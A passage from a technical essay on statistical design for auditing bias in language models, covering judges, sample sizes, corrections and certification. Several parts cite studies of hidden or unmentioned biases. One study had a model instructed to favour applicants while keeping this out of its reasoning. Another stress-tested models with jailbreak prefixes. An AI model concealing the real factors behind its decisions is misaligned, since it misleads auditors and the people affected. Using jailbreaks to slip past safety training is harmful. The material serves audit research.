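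The researchers count every change from neutral to a named person as invented bias, which is a loose criterion. They didn't check whether the judge picked the person whom the stereotype targets, and for topics such as disability, a name doesn't indicate who that is. They also didn't establish that the original verdicts were right. The experiment does show that weak judges give different verdicts on the same content, and that the verdicts change mostly in one direction.

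Language models rarely make typos, so this exact problem will seldom arise in an audit of their output, but differences in style between groups are common and can have a similar effect. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models marked essays down by 1.35 and 0.90 points for non-native phrasing, even though the content was the same and the instructions warned against this. The models showed little such bias in mathematics and programming. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' average scores for identical content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale depending on the language, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French and Italian near the bottom. An auditor comparing a chatbot's advice in Hindi and French could therefore mistake a difference in the judge's scoring for a difference in the quality of the advice.

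### Judges and demographic labels

Explicit labels seem to be less of a problem than style, at least for race and gender. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older models 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories and asked which in each pair was better. They labelled the writer of each answer or story, for example as "male" or "female", then swapped the labels. Swapping gender or race shifted the choices by no more than eight percentage points, in no consistent direction. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" shifted one model's choices between stories by 74 points, yet its explanations mentioned education only 13% of the time. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to check it for bias.

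Hiding the groups from the judge, as OpenAI did, removes the effect of labels, but style and the judge's own idea of what is harmful can still affect the scores. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) finds that judges not told whose view to take tend to agree with white, college-educated annotators. Telling them to judge as a member of another group moved their ratings closer to those of some groups and further from those of others.

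Judges also differ from people in how harmful they consider some stereotypes. In *StereoTales*, 23 models rated stereotypes about age, income, religion and immigration status as less harmful than 247 people in the UK did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points on a five-point scale. Models from US, European and Chinese companies shared this pattern, so averaging judges from different companies would not remove the gap.

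### When a gap counts as the model's

Some gaps are too large to be caused by scoring errors. Gupta and Brown had one reviewer check only 50 of their 8,100 images by hand, and the reviewer agreed with the classifier on 48. The classifier's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 87% to 99%, and the check gives almost no information about its accuracy on men and women separately. But they found men in 76.4% of images, and the classifier would have had to label more than half of the women as men to get that figure from an even split. Their main finding therefore holds despite this uncertainty, though classifier errors could produce a difference of a few points between two versions of a generator.

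For smaller gaps, the auditor needs hand-labeled examples from each group being compared. The examples should come from the model under audit, since accuracy on real photographs or another model's text may not carry over. They should also be chosen at random, because difficult cases are useful for learning how a scorer fails but not for estimating how often. When Crayton deliberately picked difficult responses, only 67% of the scorer's flags for one prompt were right, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. Labelers shouldn't know each example's group or the scorer's result, and they need a "can't tell" option.

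This takes more labels than most audits collect. Suppose the auditor of the nurses estimated t by checking 100 images of women and found 90 labeled correctly. The true value could be between about 83% and 94%, which would put the corrected share of men between about 13% and 24%. Crayton had 48 labeled responses per prompt, and the corrected gap between two prompts was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false positive rates takes about 292 true negatives per prompt.

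It can take less work to skip the correction and have people score a matched sample from both groups. If they find the same gap as the scorer, the auditor can use the scorer for the rest with more confidence. The auditor has to repeat the check whenever the scorer or the audited model changes, because a new model's style of writing or drawing may change how the scorer rates its outputs.

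## How many prompts and samples does a verdict need?

Even with a perfect scorer, an auditor sees only some of the answers a model could give to a prompt, and only some of the prompts people could send. The smallest gap the audit can detect depends on how many of each it includes.

### One prompt and two names

Suppose a model recommends engineering to John with probability p and to Mary with probability q. An auditor who wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a false-alarm rate of 5% needs about

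n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers per name. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power.

| John | Mary | Answers needed per name |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 21 |
| 55% | 45% | 390 |
| 52% | 48% | 2,450 |
| 50.5% | 49.5% | 39,000 |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so an auditor needs about four times as many answers to detect a gap half the size.

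The usual formula for the margin of error is an approximation that works poorly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that its error bars tend to be far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model says yes to John 20 times out of 20, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives a 95% interval from 83% to 100%.

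### More prompts or more answers

Most audits aim to say something about a whole kind of request, such as career advice. Let the gap on prompt i be δ + u(i), where δ is the average gap over all such requests and u(i) is the prompt's own departure from it, with variance τ². The auditor picks P prompts at random and samples k answers per group for each. If a single answer has variance σ², the variance of the estimated average gap is

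τ²/P + 2σ²/(Pk).

Raising k shrinks only the right-hand term, which comes from sampling variation. Only more prompts can shrink τ²/P.

Suppose τ is 0.10, so that a typical prompt's gap is about ten points above or below the average, and σ² is 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. The table shows four ways to divide 5,000 answers per group among prompts. The last column is the standard error multiplied by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84).

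| Prompts × answers per group | Standard error | Smallest average gap found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 5,000 | 0.100 | 28 points |
| 50 × 100 | 0.017 | 4.9 points |
| 500 × 10 | 0.011 | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 × 1 | 0.010 | 2.8 points |

With 50 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.014, however many answers the auditor collects. An auditor with a single prompt is worse off than the first row suggests, because one prompt is not enough to estimate τ.

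Using 5,000 prompts once each is barely better than using 500 ten times, and somebody has to write and check the extra prompts. If a new prompt costs as much as c pairs of answers, the cheapest design samples k = √(2σ²c/τ²) answers per group for each prompt, which is 10 when c is 2 and 50 when c is 50.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derived the same kind of formula for comparing two models on one set of questions. In one example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points.

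The size of τ has to be measured, so an auditor should estimate it in a small pilot. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared both kinds of noise across many pairs of models and found that sampling variation usually contributed more than the choice of questions. For two training runs from the same starting model on a coding test, the choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as sampling one answer per question did. The ratio in the example above is about a seventh. Comparing one model's answers for two names is probably similar to comparing two closely related models, so the example may be realistic, but Wang didn't study bias.

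A common mistake is to treat all 5,000 answers as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.010 whatever the design. With 50 prompts the right figure is 0.017. Miller found a larger gap on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The same problem arises when auditors translate one prompt into ten languages or build many résumés from one template.

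Lowering the temperature doesn't solve these problems. Miller shows that it can turn sampling variation into differences between questions, which, unlike sampling variation, don't average out with more answers per question. If the company provides the probability of a one-word answer, auditors can read it directly instead of sampling. This removes the σ² term, and 500 prompts then give a standard error of 0.0045 with one query per group for each prompt.

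### When one prompt is enough

Sometimes the auditor only cares about particular prompts. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are public, where the choice of questions adds no uncertainty because there are no others to generalize to. Similarly, someone investigating a complaint about one request to a chatbot doesn't need to test 500 other prompts. A few hundred answers to that request under each name would settle whether there is a sizable gap.

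A company that screens every applicant with the same instructions doesn't need to vary them, but the applications will change every week, so P should count applications.

### Names as a sample

The choice of names, like the choice of prompts, adds uncertainty unless the auditor only wants to know about the specific names tested. Suppose the effects of names within a group have a standard deviation of ν, and every name appears with every prompt. Using N names per group then adds 2ν²/N to the variance of the average gap.

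If ν is 0.03, the smallest average gap that the design with 500 prompts and ten answers can detect is 12 points with one name per group, 4.9 points with ten names and 3.5 points with 50. With only one name per group, most of the money spent on prompts is wasted.

This matters more in some audits than in others. In the audit of pain treatment, one name, Greg Baker, produced nearly all of an apparent gap. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender, and leaving out any one name shifted no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Leaving out any one of their 12 applications per field had equally little effect. That is reassuring, but 12 is still a small sample, and the 600 extra sets they collected to make their hiring result more precise reused the same 12 applications.

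### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who compares several groups on several tasks will get some false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) needed a strict correction for multiple comparisons because they searched for biases without choosing them in advance. A language model read some job, loan and university applications and proposed attributes that might affect a decision, typically 30 to 190 per audited model. A second model wrote two versions of each application, with and without the attribute. The researchers then used McNemar's test to check whether each of seven models favored one version, and kept the effects that the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning.

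With 50 tests, the significance threshold falls from 5% to 0.1%, and the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.29. Detecting a difference between 55% and 45% then takes about 845 answers per name instead of 390. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that the smallest detectable gap rises from 3.1 to 4.6 percentage points with 1,600 pairs of applications, a fifth of which get different decisions.

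They still found 52 effects, of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favored women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favored minority groups. For 17 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval included zero, although each effect had passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the intervals came from a method for two unrelated samples, while McNemar's test accounts for both versions describing the same applicant. Pairing removes the differences between strong and weak applicants, so an auditor who ignores it loses precision.

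The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the audit flags. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × its rank / m, and flags it and everything before it. Vohra and Ravikiran applied this correction to 36 p-values. Judging by its confidence interval, the advantage for Black applicants in their lending ratings had a p-value of about 0.002. That would look convincing in a single test, but the smallest of the 36 had to be below 0.0014 unless others were also very low.

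Either correction can help a biased model pass an audit, because a company that adds dozens of pointless comparisons makes every real gap harder to confirm. Naming one main test before collecting data avoids this, because that test needs no correction.

Checking results repeatedly as data come in also adds false alarms. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly flag an unbiased model about 14% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues used a stopping rule that is very strict at first. For a single test at the 5% level, it would require a p-value below about 0.0001 after a quarter of the data and below 0.006 after half. Together with a rule for dropping attributes unlikely to reach significance, it saved about a third of the queries.

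### "No significant gap" is not "a small gap"

Suppose an audit with 100 answers per name finds that a model says yes half the time for both John and Mary. There is no significant gap, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −12 to +12 points, so the audit can't exclude a serious bias. An audit of another model, with 10,000 answers per name, finds a gap of two points. That gap is significant, but its interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the audit has shown that the bias is below five points. A rule that passes every model without a significant gap would pass the first model, even though less is known about its bias.

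An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out gaps larger than a chosen margin, which is more useful to know. Lo and colleagues borrow the method for fairness testing from medicine, where researchers use it to show that two drugs are equivalent. A small, noisy audit helps a company pass an ordinary significance test but will almost always fail an equivalence test, so equivalence testing gives companies a reason to run larger audits.

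Showing that a gap is small takes a large sample. If both true probabilities are 50%, showing with 80% power that the gap is under five points takes about 1,700 answers per name, and showing that it is under two points takes about 10,700. If the true gap is one point, showing that it is under two takes about 31,000. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) is about claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. It proposes the label "underpowered for its own assertion" for claims whose samples are smaller than this kind of calculation requires, and the label would also fit many claims that a model is unbiased.

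The margin is a judgment about how much bias is tolerable. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) required a detector's accuracy on male and female speakers to be within two points, with 99% confidence. *Relative Bias* (2025) instead set the margin at a multiple of the spread in bias scores among other language models. That is a weak standard for an audit because a model can pass by being as biased as its competitors, and the margin widens if the competitors' scores differ a lot.

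*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin that its data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that such a margin only shows which effects the data exclude, not that the remaining ones are negligible. Reporting the tightest margin seems the best format for a public audit, since a hospital and a games company can each compare it with their own margin.

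### Planting a gap to find the detection floor

The detection floor is the smallest difference an audit can reliably find. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives an estimate, but it accounts only for the sources of noise included in the standard error formula. It also assumes that the scorer works and the code is correct.

Planting a gap tests more of the audit. The auditor takes answers that show no gap, changes a random 5% of Mary's answers from yes to no, and runs the analysis, then repeats this many times at each of several gap sizes. The floor is the smallest gap that the analysis flags in at least 80% of runs. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps this way, which tests the analysis but not the steps before it.

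Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Google's Gemma 3 27B by secretly instructing it to favor or disfavor applicants with one of 20 attributes and to keep this out of its reasoning. The audit found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. In the other six cases, the tool that checked whether the model had mentioned an attribute flagged related words in ordinary financial reasoning, so the audit discarded the biases as openly stated. These misses were unrelated to sample size, and a power calculation would not have predicted them.

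### When gaps cancel

A model can have an average gap of zero and still treat people differently on every prompt. Suppose it favors men by ten points on half the prompts and women by ten points on the other half. The average will be close to zero however large the audit is, and McNemar's test will not detect these differences. The PNAS study of résumé screening found this kind of pattern across occupations.

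The auditor can detect this pattern from the variance of the estimated gaps across prompts. If every prompt had the same true gap, sampling variation alone would produce a variance of 2σ²/k, so any excess estimates τ². In this example, with 50 prompts and 100 answers each, sampling variation alone would give a variance of 0.005, and the auditor would see about 0.015, an excess of ten standard errors. With 500 prompts and ten answers each, the figures are 0.050 and 0.060, an excess of about three standard errors. With 5,000 prompts and one answer each, the auditor has no repeated answers from which to estimate sampling variation, and so cannot detect the pattern without already suspecting which prompts to group together.

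The design that measures the average gap best is the worst at revealing gaps that cancel out across prompts. Around ten answers per prompt is a reasonable compromise, and the auditor should report the spread along with the average.

### Certifying a family of prompts

Some researchers want a guarantee that covers prompts nobody has tested. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, offer one for counterfactual prompts, with a method called LLMCert-B:

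1. Choose a request and write a version for each group, such as an instruction to complete a sentence about a profession for a man and for a woman.
2. Define a probability distribution of prefixes, which are pieces of text to put in front of the request.
3. Draw a prefix at random, add it to every version and collect one response to each.
4. Have a bias detector label the set of responses as biased or unbiased.
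5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 50 sets, and use the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased set.

The interval serves as the certificate and applies to the whole distribution of prefixes, including those the auditor never drew. This holds because the auditor drew the 50 prefixes independently at random from that distribution.

Chaudhary and colleagues used three kinds of prefix. The first was a string of 100 random tokens. The second was a mix of instructions from known jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training, with a few tokens changed at random. The third was a jailbreak with noise added to its embedding, which is possible only with open models. The table shows average results for gender on 250 requests about professions, all from models that are now outdated.

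| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Average bounds with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92–100% |

The GPT-4 results show why it helps to sample from a family of prompts. With the main jailbreak in its original form, 99.9% of GPT-4's response sets were unbiased, so testing only that wording would have missed the weakness.

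Fifty draws are too few to certify a very low rate of bias. Even if all 50 sets are unbiased, the lower bound on the rate of unbiased sets is 0.025^(1/50), or 93%, so the best interval any model could get is 93–100%. A lower bound of 99% would take 368 draws with no biased sets.

The guarantee also depends on the detector's accuracy. When Chaudhary and colleagues compared the detector with people's judgments of 490 pairs of responses about men and women, it agreed with them 76% of the time. People considered 93% of the pairs it flagged biased, but it missed half of the pairs they considered biased. At those rates, a model that produces biased pairs 20% of the time would appear to do so about 11% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds are probably too favorable. Refusals also count as unbiased, which improved the results of GPT-4, Claude and Llama on some requests.

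Another weakness is that the detector compares single responses sampled at temperature 1, with no baseline for how often it would flag two responses to the same prompt. It also flags a pair when either response is hostile enough, even if both are equally hostile. The certificate therefore bounds how often the detector flags a pair of responses as biased, not the gap between the two output distributions.

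The certificate's main limit is that it covers only prompts from the chosen distribution. The prompts tested here begin with jailbreaks, which few job seekers would use, so the results describe how the models behave under attack. A bank could apply the same procedure to random draws from last year's loan applications, with a detector suited to lending decisions. The guarantee would then cover similar applications until the applicants or the model changed.
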